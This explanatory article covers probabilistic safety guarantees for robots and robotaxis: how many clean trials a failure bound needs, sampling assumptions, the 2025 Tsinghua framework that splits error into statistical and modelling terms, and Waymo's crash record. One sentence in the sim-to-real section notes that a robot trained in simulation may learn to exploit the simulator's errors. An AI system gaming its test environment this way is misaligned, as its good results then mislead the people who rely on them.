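# Probabilistic safety guarantees for robots and other embodied AI systems

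## What a probabilistic safety guarantee for a robot states

An embodied AI system is a learned model together with the physical machine it controls. Robotaxis, delivery drones and household robots are examples. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, reserve the term for systems whose learned perception and decisions run in a loop with their surroundings, which excludes a welding robot that repeats a fixed program. A probabilistic safety guarantee for an embodied AI system is a proof that, under stated assumptions, its probability of failure is below a stated number. Researchers look for such guarantees because nobody can check a learned model against every situation it could face on a street or in a kitchen.

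The familiar example is a robotaxi, a car that carries passengers through ordinary traffic without a driver. A newer example is NEO, a humanoid household robot from the company 1X. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, it weighs about 30 kg, can lift about 70 kg, and costs $20,000, and its chores include folding laundry and unloading the dishwasher. It is less finished than the robotaxi. When The Wall Street Journal tried it in October 2025, a human operator in a VR headset controlled every task, and in July 2026 *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) still described reliable autonomy as the missing piece.

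A reader can check a chatbot's text for errors before acting on it, but a robot's errors are physical actions. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists unsafe contact, damaged equipment and physical harm among the results, some of which are irreversible. A chatbot can refuse a request and do nothing, but a robot that is balancing or carrying a load can cause harm by stopping. Filters on language help only in part, because a harmless sentence can lead to a dangerous act. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) mention a robot that heats a metal bowl in a microwave oven and starts a fire.

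A robot's safety also depends on timing. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a controller that needs 100 milliseconds to compute a batch of movements and then executes one every 20 milliseconds. The first movement is based on a camera image 100 milliseconds old, the next on one 120 milliseconds old, and so on. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so a decision that was correct when the image was taken can be wrong by the time the robot acts on it. Gao and colleagues also cite tests of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements). When its developers stored its parameters at 8-bit precision, the model ran more slowly and its success rate on real robots fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. The developers attribute the drop to the delay, although with 80 trials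 per version, chance could still account for a gap of that size.

### Three claims that sound alike

A scenario is one complete run of the system in its environment, such as one trip or one grasp attempt. A single accident refutes the claim that a robot is safe in every scenario. Researchers have proved such claims for systems in simple environments, but He and colleagues know of no self-driving car for which anyone has established one.

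"This robot has not failed in testing" describes past trials. It would remain true even if the robot failed tomorrow, and it could describe twenty trials or twenty million. If the trials took place in a simulator, the results also reflect the simulator's errors, and He and colleagues warn that the real risk may then be much higher than the estimate.

The claim that a robot's probability of failure is below one in a thousand allows for failures, so one accident does not refute it. The claim puts a ceiling on the residual risk, the probability of failure that remains after all safety measures. Given certain assumptions, a ceiling can be calculated from a test record with no failures, and a longer record gives a lower ceiling. Twenty trials without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that a robot fails less than 13.9% of the time, a ceiling few people would accept even for a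 robot that handles their glasses.

### The five parts of a guarantee

A guarantee for a household robot might read: "With 95% confidence, the probability that this robot breaks a glass during unloading is below 1% per glass, averaged over its buyers' homes, provided that the test trials were independent draws from those homes." Changing any of its five parts makes it a different guarantee.

The event here is a broken glass. The failures counted by He and colleagues include collisions, falls and excessive contact force, and a developer who counts only collisions will report a lower failure rate for the same machine. Task success, the usual measure in robotics, is a poor substitute for counting these events. Gao and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate with retries differs from 90% at the first attempt, and that a robot may use excessive force while completing a task. A person or an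 automated judge also has to detect the event. On one set of first-person videos, SuccessVQA, a model that judges from video whether a task succeeded, had a balanced accuracy of 99% on the training data but 62% on the test data, where guessing would give 50%. If a judge misses half of all breakages, a test that seems to support a 1% ceiling on the breakage rate supports only a 2% ceiling.

The 1% is an average over the operating distribution, which is how often each combination of home, glass and dishwasher occurs in real use. A robot can therefore satisfy the guarantee even if it always fails in some homes. For example, a robot that breaks every glass in one home out of two hundred, and none in the others, has a failure rate of 0.5% if all the homes use it equally.

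The unit is one glass. If breakages are independent, a 1% chance of breaking each glass means about an 18% chance of breaking at least one in a load of twenty, so the same robot can look careful or clumsy depending on the unit. The thresholds that He and colleagues collect use very different units: one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft, one in ten thousand per item for robots that handle goods, and a crash rate of five in ten million "per population" for self-driving cars. Ranking these thresholds by strictness requires knowing how many hours, items or people each one covers.

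The confidence level, here 95%, is the probability that the test procedure yields a correct ceiling, taken over the random draw of trials. It is below 100% because testers run a finite number of trials, and an unsafe robot may happen to pass them all.

The assumptions allow the trial results to be applied to the homes. The example includes the assumption of independent draws but omits others, such as that the robot on sale is the same as the robot tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* limits every claim to a particular configuration, body, environment and set of tasks, and Gao and colleagues count even a different control rate as a change to the system under evaluation. The old guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot after a software update that changes how it grips a glass.

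### Risk and confidence

The 1% and the 95% are both probabilities, and it is easy to run them together. The 1% describes the robot, and would be the same if nobody had tested it. The 95% describes the testing procedure. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write guarantees for a planner with one probability nested inside another, and for a failure rate the same form reads:

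P over test data [ P over new scenarios (failure) ≤ p ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the risk, which can be at most p. The outer probability is the confidence, and δ is the chance of a misleading test that the developer accepts. Computer scientists call a statement of this form a PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the tolerated risk.

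A bound on the failure rate and the confidence level attached to it are useful only together. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that a failure rate lies between 0 and 100% with complete confidence, but this gives a buyer no information. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, therefore treat tightness, how close the bound tends to be to the true value, as a separate requirement. Higher confidence and a tighter bound both require more trials.

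### How many clean trials a number needs

The simplest guarantee comes from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial without failure with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is therefore unlikely for a robot with a high failure rate. The tester picks n so large that a robot failing at rate p or worse would produce a clean run with probability at most δ:

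(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of trials:

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With p = 0.01, the formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. If a hundred developers each tested a robot whose true failure rate was exactly 1%, about five of them would see no failures in 299 trials and wrongly announce a rate below 1%, which is the 5% chance of error that δ allows.

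| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra trials than lowering the failure rate. Going from 90% to 99% confidence doubles the number of trials, while every tenfold cut in the failure rate multiplies it by about ten. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so at 95% confidence the required number of trials is about three divided by the failure rate.

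Solving for p instead of n gives 1 − δ^(1/n), the upper bound on the failure probability that a finished test supports. Gao and colleagues use it to show that 50 trials without a failure support a bound of 5.8% at 95% confidence, and *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates policies trained by trial and error in simulation, arrives at the 45 episodes in the table's first row. The bound also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. After 20 trials without a failure, the one-sided upper bound is 13.9% at a nominal 95% confidence, but the two-sided one is 16.8%, because a two-sided interval splits the permitted error between its upper and lower ends.

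A robot can fail during the test and still receive a guarantee, but it needs more trials. Claiming a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials if there are no failures and 473 if there is exactly one. The developer has to fix the number of trials beforehand. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees a failure at trial 200 and keeps testing until the results support the claim has given the robot extra chances to pass, and the stated confidence no longer holds. Vincent and colleagues list this practice among those that invalidate their bounds. A tester who wants the freedom to stop early needs formulas designed for that.

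These numbers are far above ordinary practice in robotics. Vincent and colleagues report that researchers commonly evaluate a learned robot policy on fewer than 50 real runs, so even a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of more than 5%. Automation can speed up testing. Gao and colleagues report that one installation of AutoEval, a system in which robot arms reset and score their own trials, completes about 850 drawer-opening and drawer-closing trials a day. At that pace, 299 trials take between eight and nine hours, but three million take nearly ten years. For a failure probability of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the requirement at three billion samples without a failure. If each sample is an hour of flight, to match the aircraft threshold, a single plane would have to fly for about 340,000 years. A method that reaches such rates with fewer trials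 has to use other knowledge, such as a simulator or a model of the machine's physics, and its guarantee then depends on that knowledge being right.

### What the sampling assumptions mean for a robot

The zero-failure bound requires no knowledge of the neural network, the hardware or the surroundings. Vincent and colleagues assume only that the trial results are independent and identically distributed, but that is a strong assumption for robots.

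Trials are independent if, once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Gao and colleagues stress that a thousand control steps within one attempt at a task count as one trial. Even separate attempts may not be independent, because they can share a room, an operator or a worn gripper. Suppose the household robot always breaks glasses in one kitchen out of ten, where the light is poor, and never in the others, so its failure rate is 10%. A tester who picks one kitchen at random and runs all 299 trials there has a 90% chance of seeing no failures and claiming a rate below 1%. The formula is correct, but it assumes 299 independent samples, and the tester has sampled only one kitchen. To sample kitchens 299 times, the tester would have to pick one at random before each trial.

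Identically distributed means that every trial comes from the same mix of scenarios. This condition fails in an example from Vincent and colleagues, where the sun sets during the test and the evening trials take place under different light from the morning ones.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition, requiring only that reordering the test and deployment cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent and identically distributed cases are always exchangeable, but repeated trials in one randomly chosen kitchen may be exchangeable without being independent. The zero-failure bound therefore requires independence, while other statistical methods need only exchangeability. Robots easily break exchangeability because people react to them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car. If a developer uses recordings of them to justify driving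 faster, some of the pedestrians will wait at the kerb instead, so the recordings are not exchangeable with what happens at the higher speed.

Distribution shift is a difference between the scenarios in the test and those in use. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives traffic density and road visibility as causes. For example, a robotaxi tested on clear days may later drive in fog. Even small changes can sharply reduce performance. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the camera viewpoint for a simulated robot arm lowered the success rate of its vision-language-action model from 95.3% to 16.8%. No number of trials from the original viewpoint would have revealed this, because extra trials reduce only statistical error, which comes from testing finitely many scenarios.

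The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real machine does. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a battery. Motor torque depends on voltage, which drops under load and as the battery ages, but simulators rarely model batteries. A mobile robot that accelerates its joints quickly enough in simulation may therefore lack the torque to do so on real hardware. The paper also distinguishes the mismatch between simulation and reality from the mismatch in how well the robot performs in each. This distinction matters for guarantees because a crude simulator can predict the failure rate quite well for a robot that tolerates such mismatches, whereas a robot trained in simulation may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, so its good results there do not carry over to the real machine.

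No sampling assumption covers attackers, because they choose a scenario in which the robot fails instead of drawing one at random.

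## The 2025 proposal for provable probabilistic safety

In June 2025, He and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, posted a proposal, since revised, for using simulators and formal verification to prove failure rates too low to establish by real trials alone. They call the goal provable probabilistic safety. A developer first proves that a system's residual risk is below a threshold θ, then repeatedly improves the system and proves a lower θ until the risk is acceptable for large-scale use. The paper is a Perspective, which argues for a research direction, and it contains no case study of a robot that has gone through the whole procedure.

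### Rare failures in complicated surroundings

He and colleagues trace the difficulty to two "curses". The curse of dimensionality is that the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the surroundings. If ten features of a street crossing can each take ten values, there are ten billion combinations, and two more features make it a trillion. The curse of rarity is that almost all the data from a fairly safe system come from uneventful operation and contain little information about failures. Embodied AI systems often need failure rates below one in a million, whereas earlier machine-learning research on rare cases usually dealt with frequencies above one in a thousand.

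Each difficulty has been manageable on its own. Deep learning can handle very many variables in Go and protein-structure prediction, where the events of interest are common. Engineers can calculate the probability of rare events on an offshore platform because the system is simple enough to analyse. A self-driving car's failures are rare, and its surroundings are too complicated for that kind of analysis.

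The quantity to bound is the residual risk:

residual risk = E[f(x)], with x drawn from P(x; φ, π)

Here x is a scenario, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is the failure probability. The symbol φ stands for the behaviour of the machine and its controller, and π for the behaviour of the surroundings, including weather, roads and other people. The distribution of scenarios depends on both, because a cautious car gets into different situations from a hasty one.

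The 2025 proposal uses the term "naturalistic" for variables that do not react to the robot, such as the weather, and would estimate their frequencies from data. For people who interact closely with the robot, it suggests assuming the worst behaviour that laws and domain knowledge leave plausible, such as actively trying to defeat the safety measures. Because the resulting figure combines averages with worst cases, it should overestimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

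It matters which variables a tester treats as naturalistic. He and colleagues include other drivers, arguing that the parameters of a traffic model do not depend on the car under test. That is reasonable for short-term reactions, since a model with fixed parameters can include drivers who brake when the car brakes. But this assumption would fail if drivers learned over several months that robotaxis always yield and began to cut in front of them.

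### Why neither full proof nor plain simulation is enough

The most reassuring result would be a proof that f(x) = 0 in every scenario, but He and colleagues think this is unrealistic for systems that have to work in many cities or homes. The time needed to verify a neural network can grow exponentially with its size, and existing tools support only some network structures. Complex environments also add more states to check.

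Simplifying the calculation makes it faster but more conservative. A verifier that cannot compute exactly where a car will go computes a larger region that certainly contains its path, and if that region touches a pedestrian, the proof fails even when the car would have passed safely. A developer can make the proof succeed by restricting how the car drives, but a car that has to allow for every movement a pedestrian could physically make would hardly move on a busy street. A probabilistic claim is easier to prove because it allows f(x) = 1 in some scenarios, as long as they are rare enough.

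In plain simulation, testers run n simulated scenarios, count the failures and calculate a confidence interval. This is feasible on a large scale, but the interval describes a simulated machine φ̂ in simulated surroundings π̂, which can differ from the real ones. Real-world testing removes this discrepancy, but He and colleagues object that it is expensive, slow and dangerous to people and property.

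The Perspective warns that simulation can severely understate risk and refers to a demonstration in its supplementary material. The supplement has proofs, comparisons with other methods and a discussion of feasibility, but no such demonstration. Its figure captions start at S2, so an illustration may have been left out during revision. No experiment is needed to show that a simulator can understate risk, since it may omit a cause of failure. But how often this happens, and by how much, have to be measured, and the Perspective offers no data of its own.

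### Where the thresholds come from

The thresholds for aircraft, goods-handling robots and self-driving cars show how low θ might have to be. For the aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, He and colleagues cite the European Aviation Safety Agency's 2012 certification specifications for normal, utility, aerobatic and commuter aeroplanes. They credit the figure of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle goods to *How reliable is robotic manipulation in the real world?*, a 2025 article in *Science Robotics* by Howe and Liu. The car figure, a crash rate of 5×10⁻⁷ "per population", comes from *How safe is safe enough for self-driving vehicles?*, published by Liu, Yang and Xu in 2019. According to He and colleagues, it is the risk that half of the respondents would accept.

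The residual-risk formula uses a probability per scenario, so a developer has to convert any of these figures given in other units before using them as θ. If a scenario is one item, the robot-arm threshold needs no conversion. If a scenario is a two-hour flight, the aircraft rate converts to a limit of 2×10⁻⁹ per flight.

The car threshold is harder to convert because "per population" specifies no period. Suppose it means crashes per resident per year, and each resident takes 500 robotaxi trips a year. The limit is then 10⁻⁹ per trip. With 50 trips a year, the limit for the same car would be 10⁻⁸. If the period were an eighty-year lifetime instead of a year, the limit per trip would be eighty times stricter. Depending on these choices, the car threshold could be as strict as the aircraft threshold or stricter, even though its stated value is 500 times larger.

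### A verified region and a sampled remainder

Many existing proofs of probabilistic safety use an intermediate model, a simplified mathematical description that covers everything the system might do. One example is an invariant set of states. If the system is in the set, it will still be there at the next step with probability above 1 − α. If the set contains no failure states, this limits the chance of failure. The calculation treats every state outside the set as unsafe, although many may be harmless, so the bound can be far too high to be useful. It also needs explicit assumptions, such as the size of the largest possible disturbance, which are hard to state for a city street. He and colleagues make the same criticism of the earlier guaranteed safe AI programme, which also aimed at quantitative guarantees.

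Direct sampling, as in the bound for clean trials, requires less knowledge of how the system works. Testers can learn more from each run by recording how narrowly it avoided failure. In traffic research, post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, and a value below zero indicates a crash. Extreme value theory describes how the smallest of many intervals are distributed, and researchers can use it to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. He et al. warn that in most practical cases the theory's assumptions may not hold, and that errors in the fitted parameters may distort the result.

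Their own framework combines proof and sampling. It divides all scenarios into a region Ω, in which formal methods prove that the system never fails, and a remainder that testers sample:

f(x) = 0 for every x in Ω, and E[f(x); x outside Ω] < θ

The second expression is the probability that a scenario lies outside Ω and ends in failure. For a car, Ω might contain the scenarios in which all road users obey traffic rules. Scenarios in which a driver runs a red light would then lie outside Ω.

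He and colleagues compare the division of labour to the way societies keep people safe. Training a model in safe values resembles moral education, and external limits on its movements resemble restrictions on behaviour. These two levels are meant to provide the proof inside Ω. Finding and reducing the remaining failures resembles punishing crimes, and relies on statistics.

A larger Ω leaves less to sample, but a large Ω is hard to identify because it has so many dimensions. He and colleagues suggest verifying a simpler description of each scenario, with a few meaningful variables in place of every pixel and joint angle, though they concede that this may miss some unusual cases. A proof about simulated brakes may also fail for real ones. The framework sets the risk inside Ω to zero, so it has no error term for a mistaken proof there. A developer could limit Ω to scenarios in which all the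 proof's assumptions hold and sample the rest, including those where a car has worn brakes. The simulator would then have to produce worn brakes as often as they occur in real cars.

### Deriving the three error terms

The condition for the remainder follows from comparing four numbers, all of them restricted to scenarios outside Ω:

- R, the risk of the real machine in its real surroundings
- A, the risk of the real machine in simulated surroundings
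- B, the risk of the simulated machine in simulated surroundings
- m, the failure rate observed in n simulated runs

Only m comes directly from the test, while R is what the developer wants to know. A describes a hybrid, such as a real car on an empty test track that reacts to virtual traffic. Adding and subtracting A, B and m changes nothing, so

R = m + (B − m) + (A − B) + (R − A)

No difference can exceed its absolute value. Replacing each bracket by its absolute value, which amounts to applying the triangle inequality several times, gives

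R ≤ m + |B − m| + |A − B| + |R − A|

The first absolute value is the statistical error. The second is the system-model error and the last is the environment-model error, which come from imperfect simulation of the machine with its controller and of its surroundings, respectively. The first theorem of He and colleagues is that if the right-hand side is below θ, then R is too.

A tester who simulates only scenarios outside Ω must multiply the observed failure rate by the share of all scenarios that fall outside Ω. If that share is 1% and the system fails in one in a thousand of those scenarios, they contribute one in 100,000 to the overall risk. The second theorem includes this factor, but the first omits it. Without it, the inequality still holds, but m approaches 100 times B and the statistical error approaches 99 times B, so the bound stays at almost 200 times the simulated risk however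 many runs the tester adds.

### A budget for a warehouse robot

A robot arm that packs goods, for example, might have to meet a threshold of 10⁻⁴ failures per item. To keep the example simple, Ω is empty. In 100,000 simulated runs the arm drops nothing, so m is zero, and at 95% confidence the statistical error is at most 3×10⁻⁵. That leaves 7×10⁻⁵ of the threshold for the two modelling errors.

Suppose one item in a thousand is a heavy bottle. The simulated gripper holds all of these bottles, but the real one is slightly worn and drops 5% of them. The system-model error is 5% of one in a thousand, or 5×10⁻⁵, and the proof remains valid.

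Suppose instead that the gripper is fine, but the arm always drops items wrapped in clear film. These items make up 10⁻⁴ of the real goods but only 10⁻⁵ of the simulated ones. The environment-model error is the difference, 9×10⁻⁵, and the total exceeds the threshold.

| Discrepancy | Statistical error, at most | System-model error | Environment-model error | Total | Below 10⁻⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
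| None | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 3×10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Worn gripper | 3×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁵ | 0 | 8×10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Too few film-wrapped items | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0 | 9×10⁻⁵ | 1.2×10⁻⁴ | No |
| Both | 3×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁵ | 9×10⁻⁵ | 1.7×10⁻⁴ | No |

In the film-wrap case, it is unsurprising that the test found no failures. The simulator produces film-wrapped items at a frequency of 10⁻⁵, so a run of 100,000 simulated items has a 37% chance of containing none. At the real frequency, that chance would have been about one in 22,000.

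More simulation would reveal the problem but wouldn't make the proof succeed. In ten million runs the arm would drop about a hundred items, so m would be close to 10⁻⁵. The statistical error would be close to zero, but the environment-model error would still be 9×10⁻⁵. The total can't fall below 10⁻⁴, the arm's true failure rate.

A tester who doesn't know about the missing film-wrapped items would enter zero in that column and report a bound of 3×10⁻⁵, less than a third of the real risk. The bound is wrong because the tester entered the wrong number, not because the inequality fails.

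The framework can also reject a robot that meets the safety threshold. Suppose the two frequencies are swapped, so that film-wrapped items make up 10⁻⁵ of the real goods and 10⁻⁴ of the simulated ones. The arm's true failure rate is then 10⁻⁵, well below the threshold, but the environment-model error is again 9×10⁻⁵, and the tester adds it to an estimate that is already too high. The bound is easy to improve by counting a difference only when it raises the risk and entering zero otherwise. The derivation still holds, and the new bound is never higher than the original.

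### How much the two theorems prove

The system-model error contains A, which depends on how the real machine behaves, and the environment-model error contains R itself. Anyone who could calculate R − A exactly from known quantities would already know R and would not need the theorem. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on bounding these errors with separate evidence. He and colleagues rate their approach as equal to a proof over all scenarios in reliability and close to simulation in feasibility. The reliability rating holds only once someone has established such bounds. If a developer guesses them, the result is an ordinary simulation study with a safety margin.

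Since f never exceeds 1, the environment-model error is always at most the total probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong scenarios. For a threshold of 10⁻⁴, that misplaced probability would have to be below one in 10,000, summed over every way real surroundings differ from simulated ones. This is a strict standard for anything as varied as street traffic.

At this threshold, a developer might do better to skip the simulator and test only in the real world. Ruling out a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes 29,956 real trials without a failure. AutoEval, an automated test installation, completes 850 trials a day and would need about five weeks. The case for a simulator is much stronger at 10⁻⁹, but its modelling errors would also have to be 100,000 times smaller.

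One clear advantage of the framework over direct testing is that evidence about the surroundings need not come from the robot. A warehouse's stock records may cover millions of items that no robot has touched, and they would show how common film-wrapped goods are. Recordings of human drivers can likewise show how common different traffic situations are. Evidence about the system-model error is harder to collect, because it requires running the real machine.

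He and colleagues' second theorem is meant to show that separating out Ω reduces the overall error. Their proof leaves both modelling errors unchanged, because scenarios in Ω have f(x) = 0 and so contributed nothing to those errors.

Only the statistical error changes. If the remainder is 1% of all scenarios, n runs outside Ω are equivalent to 100n runs drawn from all scenarios, because a tester would need about that many to get n outside Ω. The proof includes the claim that the estimate from the larger sample is always closer to the truth, which is false for random samples. With a true failure rate of 10%, ten runs may contain one failure and give the exact rate, while a hundred runs may contain thirteen and miss by three percentage points. The theorem is sound if it refers to the typical error, which falls with the square root of the sample size, so a hundredfold larger sample would make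 it about ten times smaller. If the test produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate falls a hundredfold.

A better argument for Ω concerns what a developer can prove about the modelling errors, not how large they are. Suppose a simulator overstates the share of quiet motorway driving by five percentage points. Without a verified region, the developer has to assume that this error might hide failures. If formal methods have shown that the car never fails in quiet motorway driving, the developer can ignore the excess and concentrate on how well the simulator represents all other driving.

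### Proposals for measuring the errors

To quantify the statistical error, He and colleagues start from the central limit theorem, which gives a confidence interval around the observed failure rate. The usual version of that interval has zero width when a test produces no failures, so the exact formula for zero failures is the right one in that case. For very low risks, they recommend methods that simulate dangerous scenarios more often, such as importance sampling, which then corrects for the altered frequencies.

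He and colleagues suggest density-ratio estimation to address the environment-model error. The density ratio of a scenario is its frequency in reality divided by its frequency in the simulator. For film-wrapped items the ratio is ten, so counting each simulated failure on such an item ten times turns the simulated risk of 10⁻⁵ into the correct 10⁻⁴. But the ratio has to be learned from data, and a sample of 10,000 real items has a 37% chance of including none in film. If the simulator never produces film-wrapped items, there are no simulated failures on them to reweight. They themselves describe scenario distributions as irregular, high-dimensional and hard to compare.

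They also propose reducing the errors by improving the simulator. Generative models trained on verified recordings could represent the surroundings, with extra refinement for rare and dangerous situations. For the machine, they propose identifying separate causes of mismatch in perception, decision-making and control, then adjusting the simulated version as real results come in. After the test, they could estimate the remaining gap from paired simulated and real data. These methods could plausibly make the simulator more accurate, but a guarantee needs an upper limit on the remaining error, with its own confidence level. If the statistical bound and the two limits on modelling error each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined bound is guaranteed only at 85% confidence.

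The errors also change after deployment. He and colleagues expect most features of the surroundings to remain stable for long periods, so that occasional retraining of the simulator is enough. But a software update can change the machine's behaviour at once, so they would require a new proof after each update. They know of no effective solution to this problem in practical use.

### Contrast with older methods

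Engineers have long used quantitative risk assessment to estimate the probability of accidents. They list events that could disturb normal operation, draw logic diagrams of how each might lead to an accident, and assign probabilities from past experience and expert judgement. He and colleagues criticise this process as subjective because the results can vary with the experts and methods used. They want an objective target, such as a crash rate, and scenarios sampled from a model that matches their real-world distribution.

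The proposed method still relies on judgement. Someone has to decide which events count as failures, which human behaviour to treat as worst-case, and whether the recorded data are representative. Expert lists also have an advantage over data-driven simulators, because an engineer can include a hazard that appears in no recording. In the warehouse, someone who knows that cameras misread clear film could add it to the list before the first trial.

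Probabilistic model checking is closer to the proposal because it also seeks a proven bound on the probability of failure. The user specifies the states of the system and its surroundings, along with the probabilities of moving between them. PRISM, a widely used tool, calculates the risk from this description. He et al. argue that nobody can write a complete description for a household robot or a car in city traffic. They would instead use an implicit model, which generates realistic scenarios without a list of all the transition probabilities.

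The implicit model lets the method work in far more complicated surroundings, but its errors are harder to find. In an explicit model, a reviewer can look up the probability that a pedestrian steps into the road and challenge it. With a generative model, the reviewer has to estimate that probability from samples, and rare events again require a very large number of them.

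## What robotaxi mileage can and cannot show

Robotaxis have the largest public safety record of any embodied AI system. The record comes from real streets, so using it doesn't require trusting a simulator. Waymo, which runs a ride-hailing service, publishes its mileage and crashes on a data hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

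### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016, when Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, two researchers at the RAND Corporation worked out how many miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure bound with one mile as the trial. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To rule out that rate at 95% confidence, a fleet needs

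n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09×10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone, before release, that their cars were safe enough.

The national rate later rose but has since fallen almost to where it was. It was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate, the requirement falls to 272.3 million miles. Waymo's total at the end of June was one million miles short of that, and its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they have since covered the distance that looked impossible in 2016. They did so in a commercial passenger service, not in tests before release.

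The calculation also requires that nobody died. Deaths count regardless of fault, because the human rate includes every death on the road. One that counts occurred in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's hub does not list fatal crashes separately, but its figures imply three crashes in the category "serious injury or worse", which includes deaths. The table shows how much each fatal crash changes the result, assuming one death per crash.

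| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence | Total miles needed to rule out 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 572 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 705 million |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages Waymo because the two rates count deaths differently. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national rate spreads that death over the miles of both cars, but when a Waymo collides with a vehicle outside its fleet, the death is counted against Waymo's miles alone. For crashes in general, the choice of unit makes a large difference. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, which is 1.9 per million miles counted by crash and 3.3 counted by vehicle. Waymo's own comparisons count vehicles for both Waymo and human drivers.

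Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet whose true fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles. Larger improvements can be shown in far fewer miles. A fleet with a fatality rate 80% below that of human drivers would have an 87% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes in 572 million miles, which would be enough to show at 95% confidence that it is safer. That distance is about twice Waymo's present mileage. Robotaxi mileage could soon be enough to show whether the vehicles cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, but detecting a slight improvement would take decades at anything like the current pace.

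### Which severities the record resolves

Less severe crashes happen more often, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. The crash counts below are calculated from the rates per million miles that Waymo reports for its cars and for human drivers in the same areas. The intervals assume that the human rate is known exactly and that Waymo's crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

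| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

All three reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to test deaths separately. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 20% chance of one or none.

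Figures for single cities need more care. The hub gives a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta because Waymo has had none there in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have only about two over that distance, so a fleet just as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where the expected number is about ten, a count of zero is strong evidence of a lower crash rate.

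The reduction also varies with the type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. At 271.3 million miles the reduction is still 96%, with 15 crashes against an expected 404, and the interval has narrowed to about 94% to 98%. Injury crashes with pedestrians are down 93%, and those with cyclists 86%.

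Front-to-rear collisions have fallen much less, by 48%. They account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183), compared with about one in six for human drivers. This is to be expected if Waymo's cars rarely hit anyone but cannot prevent other drivers from running into them.

### The human benchmark

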